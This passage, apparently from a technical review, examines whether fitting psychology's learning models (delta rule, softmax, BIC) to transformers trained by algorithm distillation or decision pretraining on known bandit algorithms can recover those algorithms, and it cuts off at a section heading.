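# Testing cognitive-model fitting on transformers trained to run known algorithms

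## What is being tested, and why use a transformer whose algorithm is known?

Cognitive modelling is a method from psychology that uses a person's choices to infer how they learn. A researcher writes candidate learning rules as equations, tunes each equation's parameters to predict the recorded choices as well as possible, and treats the equation that predicts best as a hypothesis about the process behind the choices. Much of this work uses the bandit task, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". The participant repeatedly chooses among a few options, called arms, and can learn about each arm's rewards only by trying it. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses a running example with two arms and 1,000 trials, in which one arm gives a point with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8.

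Researchers now run the same kind of task on language models. The prompt lists the earlier choices and their rewards, the model names an arm, the experimenter draws a reward, and the next prompt includes it. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, fitted eight variants of a simple learning equation to the choices of four language models and called the result a "mechanistic account" of how the models learn. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, fitted one such equation to the choices of DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5. Typical learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.33, and they wrote that the fit revealed the models' "underlying strategies" of slow learning and almost deterministic choice.

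These readings go from "this equation predicts the choices" to "this is how the network learns". To check that inference, a researcher needs a network whose way of learning is already known. Transformers are the kind of neural network that underlies current language models, and a small one may meet this need because a researcher can train it to imitate a chosen algorithm.

### How choices become a learning rate

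The equation in question has two parts. The first is the delta rule, also called the Rescorla–Wagner rule. It keeps one number for each arm, the estimated value $Q$, and after each payoff $r$ it moves the chosen arm's value a fixed fraction of the way towards that payoff:

$$Q_{t+1}(k) = Q_t(k) + \alpha\,[\,r_t - Q_t(k)\,]$$

The fraction $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. Near 0, the value averages over a long past; at 1, it simply equals the last payoff. The second part, the softmax rule, turns values into choice probabilities:

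$$P_t(k) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_t(k)}}{\sum_i e^{\beta Q_t(i)}}$$

$\beta$ is the inverse temperature. At $\beta = 0$ the choices are random, and as $\beta$ grows, nearly all of them go to the higher-valued arm.

Suppose an agent chooses arm A and gets 1 point, chooses A again and gets nothing, then switches to arm B. With both values starting at 0, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 2$, the two rules give these numbers:

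| Trial | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of A | Choice | Payoff | Probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | A | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.73 | A | 0 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.62 | B | – | 0.38 |

The likelihood of the sequence is the product of the last column, about 0.138. In general, it is the product, over all trials, of the probability the model assigns to the actual choice, given everything that came before. Fitting means searching for the parameters that maximize this product. In practice, researchers add up the logarithms of the probabilities instead, because a product of a thousand fractions can be too small for a computer to store.

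At a learning rate of $\alpha = 0.1$, the product falls to 0.125, about what a fair coin would give, and at $\alpha = 0.9$ it rises to 0.195. Both learning rates give arm A a value of exactly 0.09 before the third choice, so that choice has the same probability under both, and the whole difference comes from the second choice. Three choices are far too few to estimate both parameters, so a search that can vary both moves towards $\alpha = 1$ and unlimited $\beta$, where the likelihood approaches 0.25.

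A model with more parameters can nearly always reach a higher likelihood, so a comparison between models needs a penalty for them. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a common one:

$$\mathrm{BIC} = -2\ln \hat{L} + k \ln T$$

$\hat{L}$ is the highest likelihood the model reaches, $k$ is the number of its free parameters and $T$ is the number of choices. The model with the lowest score wins. On the three trials above, the delta rule with softmax scores 4.97 at its best and the fair coin, which has no parameters, scores 4.16, so the coin wins. Over 1,000 trials, each added parameter adds 6.9 points to the score, so the log-likelihood has to rise by about 3.5 to offset it.

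### Checking the method on simulated choices

Psychologists know that a fit can go wrong, so they routinely run two checks. In parameter recovery, the researcher picks parameter values, simulates the model's choices on the task with those values, fits the model to the simulated choices and sees whether the original values come back. Wilson and Collins did this 1,000 times for the delta rule with softmax on their two-armed task. The recovered values agreed fairly well with the true ones, and agreed best when the inverse temperature $\beta$ was between 1 and 10. Outside that range, the learning rate also became harder to recover. One reason is that once choices are almost deterministic, raising $\beta$ further changes hardly any of them.

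This matters for the language-model fits, because Wang and colleagues capped the inverse temperature at 5, and the group estimate was within 0.02 of the cap in all but one condition. Wilson and Collins say that a solution at the edge of the permitted range is often, though not always, a red flag. Wang and colleagues take their estimates as a sign that the language models choose almost deterministically, but they later add that a richer cognitive model might show the ceiling to be an artefact of a wrong equation.

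Model recovery applies the same check to whole models. The researcher simulates choices from every candidate model, fits every candidate to every simulated data set, and counts how often the comparison selects the model that produced the data. These counts form the confusion matrix. Wilson and Collins tested five candidates: random responding, repeating after a win and switching after a loss, the delta rule, a "choice kernel" that tends to repeat recent choices regardless of reward, and a combination of the delta rule and the choice kernel. When the simulated choices were noisy, BIC selected the combined model for only 30% of the data sets that model had generated. With less noise, the five models were much easier to tell apart.

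They also calculated how likely each winning model was to have produced the data, because a researcher with real data knows which model won and wants to know which one produced the data. In the noisy setting, this chance was 97% for the combined model but only 54% for random responding, even though BIC never missed a truly random responder, because noisy learners can look random too. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) reports a similar problem in a small pilot with ten simulated participants at each setting, whose choices mixed two components. When one component had a weight of only 0.1, the comparison dropped it for six of the ten participants in one case and eight in the other.

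More trials and better task design can reduce errors like these. But the simulated agent is normally one of the models being compared, and no amount of data removes this deeper limit. The 97% figure holds only if one of the five candidates produced the choices. Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a "best-case scenario" and point out that a comparison ranks only the models someone thought to include.

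A few researchers have simulated agents from outside the list. In *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, Nassar and Gold (2013) simulated learners whose learning rate jumps after a surprising outcome and then falls again, and fitted them with an ordinary delta rule whose rate is fixed. The fixed-rate model clearly beat random choice on BIC, but its parameter estimates were wrong, and their confidence intervals did not reveal the errors. More adaptive learners had lower typical learning rates, yet their fitted rates were higher. Their fitted inverse temperatures were also lower, which made learners with changing rates look as if they explored more.

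Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did both kinds of check in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*. Their model adds to the softmax a bonus for uncertain arms and a bonus for repeating the last choice. On data generated by the model itself, every true group-level value fell inside its 90% interval. They then fitted the model to three standard bandit algorithms: upper confidence bound (UCB), which adds a bonus to each arm's estimated value for having had few tries; Thompson sampling, which draws a possible value for each arm from its current beliefs and picks the arm with the highest; and epsilon-greedy, which picks the best-looking arm except on a fixed share of trials, when it picks at random. The fit correctly gave UCB a large uncertainty bonus. It also gave all three algorithms a repetition bonus, although none of them contains one. They repeat choices because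 the arm that looks best usually still looks best one trial later. Zhang and colleagues therefore call their coefficients a "projection framework", meaning the closest description possible within the model, which is a much weaker claim than calling them "underlying strategies".

All of these simulated agents, whether or not they are on the list, are short programs written by hand. A language model is a trained network with billions of weights, so a clean confusion matrix for five short programs is weak evidence that model fitting would work on a language model.

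### A network with a known target

Language models can play bandit tasks because of in-context learning, in which a trained network adapts to a new task using the information in its input while its weights stay fixed. The network's in-context algorithm is the rule it uses to make its next choice from the history in its input. A commercial language model learns this rule by training on text. Nobody specified it, so there is no known algorithm to compare a fitted delta rule with.

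Two training methods give a transformer an in-context algorithm with a stated target. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of them, algorithm distillation (AD). Researchers run a learning algorithm, the teacher, on many tasks, save its histories, and train a transformer, the student, to predict each action from the history before it. The teacher is the target, and the trained student improves at new tasks with its weights fixed.

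*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduces decision pretraining (DPT), which trains a transformer to predict the best action in a task from a set of past interactions with it. Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting transformer acts the same way as posterior sampling, the general form of Thompson sampling, which draws one possible environment from its current beliefs and takes the best action for that environment.

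Such a student is a neural network of the same broad type as a language model, so testing on it could reveal fitting failures that come from how transformers process a history. It can also play as many trials as the researcher needs. A person gets tired after a few hundred trials, and with so little data a researcher cannot easily tell whether a parameter came out wrong because the sample was small or because the equation was wrong. With a million trials, a small sample can no longer explain the error.

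The largest gain is probably that the researcher can read a small student's exact choice probabilities in one pass. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, each trial yields a single letter, sampled from a distribution the researcher cannot see. Estimating a choice probability of 0.7 with a standard error of 0.01 would require giving the model the same history about 2,100 times. Hayes and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the answers deterministic. Any noise in their fitted softmax therefore cannot come from randomness in the agent and must stand in for something the equation leaves out. Exact probabilities avoid this confusion. The researcher can also inspect the student's internal activity.

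The researcher knows which algorithm the transformer was trained to imitate, but the transformer may not have learned it exactly. Laskin and colleagues, for example, report that their transformer learned faster than the algorithm whose histories it was trained on. Before fitting any cognitive model, the researcher therefore has to compare the transformer with the algorithm on each history and find where they differ.

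No published study appears to have run the whole test, which involves training a student on a known teacher, fitting psychology's candidate models to the student, and seeing which one fits best. Existing work covers parts of the test through recovery studies with hand-written agents, analyses of what students learn, and cases simple enough to work out on paper.

### Three meanings of "the same algorithm"

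Suppose the delta rule fits a student's choices better than the other models do, and someone concludes that fitting has identified the student's algorithm. That conclusion could mean at least three things, each requiring different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the student and the delta rule give the same choice probabilities after every possible history. Laskin and colleagues use "algorithm" in this sense, to mean a function from long histories to probabilities over actions, regardless of the internal computation. A fit can't establish even this claim, because it scores only the histories that occurred. In the equal-payoff task of Wang and colleagues, at the strictest sampling setting, DeepSeek switched arms after only 3% of its losses, and in 97% of runs it chose one arm at least four-fifths of the time. Such data contain almost no histories in which both arms were sampled adequately,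 so two quite different rules could agree on nearly all the histories observed. For a small student, testing every short history partly solves this problem. With two arms and payoffs of 0 or 1, each trial has four possible outcomes, so a computer can test all of the roughly one million histories of ten trials.

A stronger claim is that the two keep the same summary of the past. The delta rule keeps only one value per arm, while another learner might keep the number of tries and the number of wins. We can sometimes tell these summaries apart from the agent's choices. Starting from a value of 0, the delta rule with $\alpha = 0.5$ values arm A at 0.25 after a win and then a loss, but at 0.5 after a loss and then a win. The average payoff is 0.5 in both cases. If an agent chooses differently after the two orders, it must be keeping some information about order, not just the numbers of tries and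 wins.

Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues used the same logic in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, with data from 862 people playing a four-armed bandit. Their best hand-written model of the delta-rule type predicted 60.6% of the choices of held-out participants. Replacing its equations with flexible neural networks, while keeping its narrow memory, raised this only to 60.8%. A recurrent network without that memory restriction reached 68.3%. The hand-written model was limited by what it could remember, so no change to its update formula would have closed the gap.

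But an agent's choices show only the minimum it must remember, and it may remember more. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) tested behaviour and internal states separately, in recurrent networks trained across many tasks. The networks acted like the Bayes-optimal agent, which makes the best use of its uncertain beliefs, and their states could approximately replace that agent's summary of its experience. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) compares states in the same way but describes the earlier result less favourably. It says the networks' choices converged to the optimal ones while their internal states differed from the smallest summary that would have sufficed. Both descriptions can be true if the networks kept the Bayesian summary along with other information.

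The strongest claim is that the student goes through the same internal steps. Two agents can agree on every choice, and even on the summary, without doing so. For example, a Bayesian learner might start with all payoff probabilities equally likely and count wins and tries for one arm. Its estimate after $s$ wins in $n$ tries is $(s+1)/(n+2)$. A delta rule that starts at 0.5 and uses learning rates of 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on always gives the same estimates, but it does so by correcting an error rather than by counting and dividing. Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, prove an equivalence of this kind for a two-armed bandit in which the arms' payoff probabilities mirror each other.

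The ordinary fixed-rate delta rule also has an equivalent that a transformer could compute instead. The rule's value for an arm equals a weighted sum of all the payoffs from that arm, with the latest weighted by $\alpha$, the one before by $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, and so on. In the worked example this gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, the same value as before. A transformer has the entire history in its input at every trial, and its basic operation, attention, takes weighted averages over earlier positions. It could therefore match a delta rule perfectly without updating a stored value. A psychologist who reported an "update" driven by "prediction errors" would then describe the wrong mechanism, even though the account fit every choice.

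Looking inside the network helps with this third claim but may not settle it. In its experiments, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that the usual standards for explaining a network's internals did not lead to a unique explanation of a fixed behaviour. Several sub-networks reproduced the same behaviour, and several different algorithms passed the causal tests for matching the same network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) estimates whether two networks share an interpretation without first producing one. A claim that a student follows the steps of a delta rule has to specify which internal quantity represents the value, and how the next choice should change when an experimenter changes that quantity.

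## What algorithm does a transformer learn from another algorithm's histories?

Laskin and colleagues collected histories for algorithm distillation by repeatedly drawing a task at random and running the teacher until it had mastered the task. Each history therefore starts with clumsy trials and ends with competent ones.

The transformer then reads stretches of these histories and, at every step, gives a probability for each action the teacher might take next. Training adjusts the network's weights $\phi$ to minimize

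$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_n \sum_t \ln P_\phi\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_t^{(n)}\big)$$

where $a_t^{(n)}$ is the teacher's action at step $t$ of history $n$, and $h_t^{(n)}$ is what came before it. Apart from the minus sign, this is the log-likelihood that a psychologist maximizes when fitting a delta rule, with a network in place of the equation. Rewards appear only in the input, and the student gets no credit for earning them.

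After training, the researcher freezes the weights and lets the student play a new task in a closed loop. The student's context, the stretch of history in its input, starts empty. At each step, the student samples an action from its own probabilities, and the action and its reward join the context for the next prediction. Once the context is full, the oldest steps drop out. Because the student now learns from its own choices, an early departure from the teacher changes the evidence it receives later.

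Laskin and colleagues first tried this on a bandit task with 10 arms and 100 trials, using UCB as the teacher. Odd-numbered arms were better 95% of the time during training, and even-numbered arms were better 95% of the time at test. They compared the student with RL², a recurrent network trained directly to earn reward across many tasks. Both learned well on tasks like those in training, but only the student also learned well after the reversal, doing nearly as well as UCB. A transformer trained only on expert behaviour, which showed no learning, did poorly in both conditions.

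This result is unsurprising because UCB chooses using the payoffs and counts it has seen so far, regardless of how often odd arms were good in other tasks. A perfect copy of UCB would therefore handle the reversed tasks as well as UCB does. RL² maximizes reward on the training tasks, where favoring odd arms earns more. However, even arms were already better 5% of the time in training, which makes the test milder. The scores also measure reward, and different choice rules can earn the same amount.

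### Why the student can differ from its teacher

The transformers trained by Laskin and colleagues learned faster than the algorithms they were trained to imitate in several navigation tasks, partly because of how the researchers recorded the histories. One of these algorithms, A3C, ran 100 copies of the agent in parallel and pooled what they learned, but each saved history showed only one copy. The transformer was trained on histories in which an agent appears to improve quickly from little experience, because they omit the experience of the other 99 copies.

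They also trained a teacher without the parallel copies, a single-actor A3C, on 2,048 versions of Dark Key-to-Door, in which an agent on a 9 × 9 grid must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Each run lasted 2,000 episodes, and they kept every tenth one. The student trained on these 200-episode histories again learned much faster than the teacher.

A simplified case shows what this thinning does to a learning rate. Suppose the teacher is a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.05, it keeps choosing one arm, and the arm always pays the same amount $r$. Each update leaves 95% of the gap between the value $Q$ and the payoff, so ten updates give

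$$Q' = r - 0.95^{10}(r - Q)$$

and close $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$ of the gap. In a history that shows only every tenth trial, this teacher looks like a learner with a rate of 0.40. A fit that returned 0.40 for the student would be right about the student and wrong about the teacher by a factor of eight.

When payoffs are noisy, the best possible imitation is no longer a delta rule with any fixed rate. The last ten payoffs carry 0.40 of the weight, but the student sees only one of them, which carries 0.03. It has to estimate the nine hidden payoffs, which carry the other 0.37, from the arm's other payoffs and the teacher's later choices.

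A short context hides information in a similar way. If the student's context covers only the last 20 tries of an arm, then $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of the weight in this teacher's value comes from information from before those tries. Laskin and colleagues also cut their training stretches from random points in the histories, so a stretch often began when the teacher was already competent. A student trained this way may learn to treat one early success as a sign of an experienced teacher, which alone could make it learn faster.

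Even routine training techniques can change what the student learns. For a hard version of their grid task with five actions, Laskin and colleagues used label smoothing, which takes 20% of the weight off the observed action and spreads it evenly over all five. If the teacher is certain to take some action, a student that minimizes training loss gives that action a probability of only 0.84. Researchers who fitted a cognitive model to that student would detect random choices that the teacher never made.

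Students do not always learn faster than their teachers. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) describes a limitation of the method, which is that students tend to copy their teachers' gradual updates, including the caution built into some teachers. The two findings are compatible if students learn at the pace visible in their data. A clean test of model fitting would use complete histories from the first trial, a context long enough to hold them and no label smoothing. If one teacher produced all the histories and its choice probabilities depend only on the visible past, the ideal student has exactly the teacher's policy.

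### One student, many teachers

A researcher might instead vary the teacher, giving each history its own learning rate without recording the rate in the history. Let $\theta$ stand for the teacher's hidden parameters, $w(\theta)$ for the share of histories that come from such a teacher, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ for its choice probabilities. The training loss is lowest when the student gives each action its true probability given the history:

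$$\bar P(a \mid h_t) = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid h_t)\, \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t), \qquad p(\theta \mid h_t) \propto w(\theta) \prod_{s<t} \pi_\theta(a_s \mid h_s)$$

The ideal student is thus a weighted average of the teachers' policies, with each teacher's weight depending on how well it would have predicted the choices so far. The payoff probabilities cancel out of these weights as long as the researcher assigns teachers to tasks at random, because an arm's payoff probability doesn't depend on which teacher pulls it.

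Suppose two teachers are equally common, with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.9 and an inverse temperature of 2. The three choices in the earlier example (a win on arm A, a loss on A, then a switch to B) have a likelihood of 0.125 under the slow teacher and 0.195 under the fast one, which gives them weights of 0.39 and 0.61. If B now yields 1 point, the slow teacher would choose it again with probability 0.51 and the fast teacher with probability 0.83. The student's probability is the weighted average, 0.71, whereas a delta rule with the average learning rate of 0.5 would give 0.62.

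The student also differs in kind from any fixed-rate delta rule. Its second choice of A, right after the win, was more typical of the fast teacher, so it raised that teacher's weight and makes the student react more strongly to a payoff from B. In a fixed-rate delta rule, a choice determines only which value gets updated and cannot change the learning rate for the other arm.

What happens when this student plays in a closed loop? Each factor $\bar P(a_t \mid h_t)$ is a fraction, with the average likelihood of the choices up to trial $t$ on top and that of the choices before trial $t$ below. Multiplied together, the fractions cancel all along the chain, which leaves

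$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \bar P(a_t \mid h_t) = \sum_\theta w(\theta) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

The right-hand side is the probability of the same choices if one randomly drawn teacher plays the whole run. The ideal student's runs therefore have the same distribution as runs by randomly drawn teachers, even though a single network with fixed weights produces all the student's runs.

An even simpler pair of teachers shows how a run settles into one teacher's behavior. One teacher repeats its last choice with probability 0.9, the other with probability 0.1. At its first opportunity, the student repeats with probability 0.5. If it repeats, it gives the repeating teacher a weight of 0.9, which raises the chance of another repetition to 0.82. After a second repetition, the chance is 0.89. An early switch would instead have made further switching more likely. The student therefore becomes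 a "repeater" or a "switcher" by chance, and its own choices then keep it that way.

This matters when a researcher runs one student many times and fits each run separately, as if the runs were participants. With long enough runs, the fitted learning rates would vary as the teachers' rates do. Each estimate might describe its run accurately, but the spread wouldn't reflect individual differences, because every run comes from the same student. Fitting a single rate to all the runs together would be no better, since that rate might not describe any of them. Clearing the context and running the student again would reveal the problem, because its new learning rate would be independent of the previous one, whereas a person who learns quickly in one session should tend to do so in the next.

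This result is a derivation for the ideal student, and none of the distillation experiments discussed here tested it by fitting each run separately. It also requires the whole run to fit in the context. With a shorter context, the early choices that determined the apparent learning rate eventually drop out, and that rate could drift mid-run.

### How closely trained students match

Real students are not ideal, so the next question is how near training gets them. Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, proved a guarantee for algorithm distillation. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected total payoffs $R$ of student and teacher satisfy

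$$|R_{\text{student}} - R_{\text{teacher}}| \le c\,T^2 \left( \sqrt{\frac{\ln(\mathcal{N}\,T/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon} \right)$$

$T$ is the number of trials in a history, $n$ the number of histories and $c$ a constant. $\mathcal{N}$ measures how varied the available networks are, by counting the example networks needed for every available network to be close to at least one of them. $\varepsilon$ measures how far the best available network is from the teacher. The proof assumes that the histories are independent, that training finds the network with the highest likelihood, and that every payoff is between −1 and 1. A companion bound covers the choice probabilities. Both bounds also apply to the mixture of teachers above, because its histories have the same distribution as those of the single averaged policy.

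At realistic sizes, the guarantee is weak. With 100,000 histories of 200 trials, $\delta = 0.05$ and $c = 1$, the bound would be about 364 even if the only available network were a perfect one. An agent in a bandit with payoffs of 0 or 1 can't earn more than 200 in that many trials. The theorem shows that the gap eventually closes with more data, but it doesn't show that any particular student has closed it.

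The average in the theorem is also taken over the histories that the teacher produces, so it covers rare histories only weakly and impossible ones not at all. A UCB teacher tries every arm early on, so the theorem doesn't cover what its student does when one arm has gone untried for 50 trials. In early experiments, Lin and colleagues noticed that their students generalized poorly to shifted rewards and longer runs. The students did much better on familiar tasks. In a five-armed bandit with payoffs of 0 or 1, the student of a UCB teacher had the same regret (the payoff an agent loses by not always choosing the best arm) as UCB throughout.

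Matching an algorithm's regret is weaker evidence that a transformer has learned it than matching its choices. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) measured both. One of their untrained networks had a total variation distance of 0.490 from UCB's choice probabilities (0 means identical and 1 means no overlap), yet its average return differed from UCB's by only 0.031.

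Their main comparison is the most direct test so far of whether a student acquires its teacher's policy. They trained six-layer transformers on freshly generated histories from two known teachers. The UCB teacher played four-armed bandits for up to 16 trials. The other teacher used tabular Q-learning, which extends the delta rule to tasks where actions also change the state. Q-learning moves the value of an action in a given state towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. This teacher had a learning rate of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.9, and chose at random 10% of the time. It acted for at most 16 steps in random environments with five states and three actions.

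| Teacher | Student, training length | Untrained, training length | Student, double length | Untrained, double length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.009 | 0.490 | about 0.019 | 0.481 |
| Q-learning | 0.016 | 0.408 | 0.067 | 0.490 |

The entries are average total variation distances from the teacher, so both students are very close to it at the training length. But two Q-learners that choose randomly 10% of the time are 0.9 apart when they disagree about the best action, so an average of 0.016 could mean either a tiny error on every history, or a perfect match on about 98% of histories and the wrong best action on the rest. This difference matters for model fitting because concentrated errors can look like a systematic strategy.

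Small errors also add up in a closed loop. Wu and colleagues prove that the difference in expected return between student and teacher is at most the range of possible returns times the sum of the expected distances at each step. The proof pairs a run of the student with a run of the teacher and uses the same random draws for both, so the runs stay identical until the first differing choice. If the average distance of 0.016 held at each of 16 steps of the student's own runs, at least 74% of the paired runs would never diverge. At 0.067 over 32 steps, the distances sum to 2.1, and any sum above 1 makes the bound uninformative because it exceeds the range of possible returns.

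The Q-learning student lost more accuracy on longer histories than the UCB student, as Wu and colleagues had predicted from the structure of the algorithms. UCB needs only the number of tries and the total payoff for each arm, and attention can add these up across the whole history at once. Q-learning uses values from earlier updates to compute later ones, so Wu and colleagues' general construction for such algorithms needs more layers as the history grows. The Q-learning student's distance rose by 0.051 and the UCB student's by 0.010, and the Q-learning student's rose more in all five training runs. This supports the prediction, but Wu and colleagues, who also probed the students' internal states, point out that it does not identify how either student does its computation.

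The bandit delta rule, which matters most for psychology, falls between these two. Its values don't feed into one another, but the weight of each payoff depends on how often the agent has tried that arm since. A transformer could count the later tries first and then take the weighted sum, so the delta rule may be easier to extend to long histories than Q-learning. Wu and colleagues did not test it.

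### Has the student only learned to recognize the task?

Sam Marks (2022), in *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, doubted that the students of Laskin and colleagues had learned a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Marks's example was Dark Room, a 9 × 9 grid with one invisible goal square. The agent sees only its own coordinates and gets a reward for reaching the goal. The goal stays in the same place across episodes, so a single successful episode in the context reveals its location. A student could do well by returning to where it last got a reward and otherwise wandering, while making more mistakes when the history looked like a beginner's. Marks strongly suspected that the students had learned little more than this.

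Laskin and colleagues compared their students with transformers trained on expert histories, and most of those transformers failed to improve in context. Marks considers this comparison inconclusive because expert episodes nearly always succeed, so a student trained on them almost never sees a failure and cannot learn to respond to one. For Marks, strong evidence of a fairly general algorithm would have been a student trained only on Dark Room learning a different kind of task in context, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes.

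This suspicion is reasonable because A3C's next move depends on its network's weights and the experience of 100 parallel actors, and the saved history contains neither in full. To predict the move as well as possible, a student has to estimate which task this is and how far the teacher has progressed. Even an ideal student of such a teacher would therefore rely partly on recognizing the task. UCB's choice probabilities are fully determined by the visible history, so an ideal student of UCB doesn't need to recognize the task, though an actual student may still do so as a shortcut.

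One experiment seems to be evidence against simple recall. Laskin and colleagues trained students on different numbers of the 6,561 possible Dark Key-to-Door tasks and tested them on held-out ones. Students trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks did not learn in context, those trained on 37 to 151 learned a little, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 did best. The best students cannot simply have looked up a stored policy for each test task. But each task is a pair of squares, one for the key and one for the door, and a random sample of 1,212 tasks almost certainly includes every square in both roles, so the held-out tasks would only be new pairings of familiar squares. Familiarity with the squares doesn't fully explain the results either, because with 151 training tasks about 72% of new pairings would already consist of familiar squares, and those students still performed poorly.

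Laskin and colleagues also started students off with part of a teacher's learning history, taken from anywhere between near-random and near-expert play. The distilled student improved on what it saw until it was nearly optimal, while the expert-trained student roughly kept to the level it was given. So the distilled student was not merely continuing at the skill level in its context. It could still have been using Marks's heuristic, though, since one visit to the goal in the borrowed history would be enough for that.

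Later results on generalization have been mixed. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) tested distilled students as a baseline on 20 held-out Dark Room goals and found little improvement within a run, especially on larger grids, where finding the goal for the first time takes systematic exploration and returning to a known reward doesn't help. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) write that earlier attempts to scale distillation to many domains showed limited generalization to unseen tasks.

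Work on simpler prediction problems suggests that the training data can determine whether a transformer memorizes its training tasks or learns a general rule. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that as the variety of training tasks grew, on problems including urn draws and linear regression, transformers shifted from behaving like a predictor that had memorized those tasks to behaving like one that generalizes. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) saw a similar transition with linear functions, from a solution that worked only on the kinds of function in training to one that worked on all linear functions. Neither paper studied transformers trained on a reinforcement-learning algorithm's histories, so how much variety those transformers need remains an open question.

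In a bandit task, the two possibilities predict different choices. Suppose that in every training task one arm won with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. After three wins in six tries on arm A and two wins in four on arm B, the evidence favors neither arm, so a student that only recognizes tasks should not prefer either. UCB picks B because it has tried B less often. A researcher can give the student this history and measure the probability it assigns to B. Wu and colleagues found that their student closely matched UCB, so it was probably not a pure task recognizer on the histories they tested, but a student trained on only a few distinct bandits could still be one.

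## Does a decision-pretrained transformer sample from a Bayesian posterior?

When a transformer is trained to imitate a UCB teacher, anyone can run UCB and compare the student with it. In decision pretraining (DPT), the transformer learns only from the best arm of each training task, and the data need not include any examples of posterior sampling, the algorithm it supposedly ends up with. The argument that it learns posterior sampling relies on a proof by Lee and colleagues about an ideal network, so a researcher who wants a student with a known algorithm has to find out how far a real network is from that ideal.

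### How best-arm labels lead to posterior sampling

To make one training example, a researcher draws a task at random, lets some policy play it, and labels the resulting record of choices and payoffs with the task's best arm. For their bandits, Lee and colleagues drew five average payoffs between 0 and 1, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and had the collecting policy choose arms at random, with frequencies that varied between records. They made 100,000 records of up to 500 trials. The transformer gives a probability for each arm after every trial of a record, and training minimizes

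$$-\sum_t \ln P_\phi(a^* \mid D_t)$$

where $D_t$ is the first $t$ choices and payoffs and $a^*$ is the best arm. The label is the same at every trial, even at the start, when the record says almost nothing about which arm is best.

Take two arms whose payoff probabilities are each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a record that consists of one win on arm A. A is now the better arm with probability 2/3, so about two-thirds of the training records that begin this way carry the label A. The network has to give the same output for all of them, and its loss is lowest when it gives A a probability of 2/3. In general, the ideal output is

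$$P(a^* = a \mid D) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid D)\,\mathbf{1}[a \text{ is best in } \tau]$$

where $\tau$ runs over the possible tasks and $P(\tau \mid D)$ is the posterior, the probability of each task given the record. Choosing an arm at random with these probabilities is equivalent to drawing one task from the posterior and taking its best arm, which is posterior sampling. The student gets there in one step, without drawing a task.

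Posterior sampling differs from the Bayes-optimal behavior that *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* looked for in recurrent networks. If one trial remains after the win on A, a Bayes-optimal agent chooses A, because its expected payoff is 2/3 and B's is 1/2. A posterior sampler still chooses B a third of the time, even though it has no later trial to use what it learns.

### What the proof requires

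Lee and colleagues assume in their proof that the network outputs exactly the right probability for every record. They justify this with a general bound on the average squared error, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training records. The bound is weak at realistic sizes. Their bandit transformer has about 49,000 weights in its attention and feed-forward layers. If each takes 32 bits, the bound guarantees an average error of about 0.05 in total variation distance (TV) only after about 870 million records. Real networks usually do much better than such worst-case bounds, but finding out how much better requires measuring the error.

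A second requirement is that the policy that collects the records must choose using only the visible history. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a task is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the payoffs times the probability of the collector's choices. If the collector meets the requirement, the last factor is the same for every task and cancels. Lee and colleagues call such a collector compliant, and prove that any two compliant collectors lead to the same ideal student as long as they can produce the same records.

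Suppose instead that the collector knows the best of two arms and picks it 75% of the time. Two choices of A multiply the odds that A is best by nine, whatever the payoffs. A student trained on these records would learn to favour arms that were chosen often. When Lee and colleagues biased their collector towards the best arm, the student's choices from fixed records came to resemble those of a lower-confidence-bound rule, which marks down arms with few tries. In a closed loop, where the student's own choices are added to the record, the ideal student of such data would also treat those choices as evidence, so it could grow more confident in an arm just because it had chosen it.

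The records must also cover the histories that the student will produce. In the theorem of Lin and colleagues, the bound on the payoff gap grows with the square root of the ratio of the target algorithm's probability of making a series of choices to the collector's. If the collector chooses uniformly among five arms, each trial can multiply this ratio by up to five, so it can reach about $10^{140}$ over 200 trials. In their experiment, Lin and colleagues took half the records from Thompson sampling, the target, and half from uniform choice. Every history the target can produce is then at least half as likely in the training data as under the target, so the ratio is at most 2.

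### The evidence from regret

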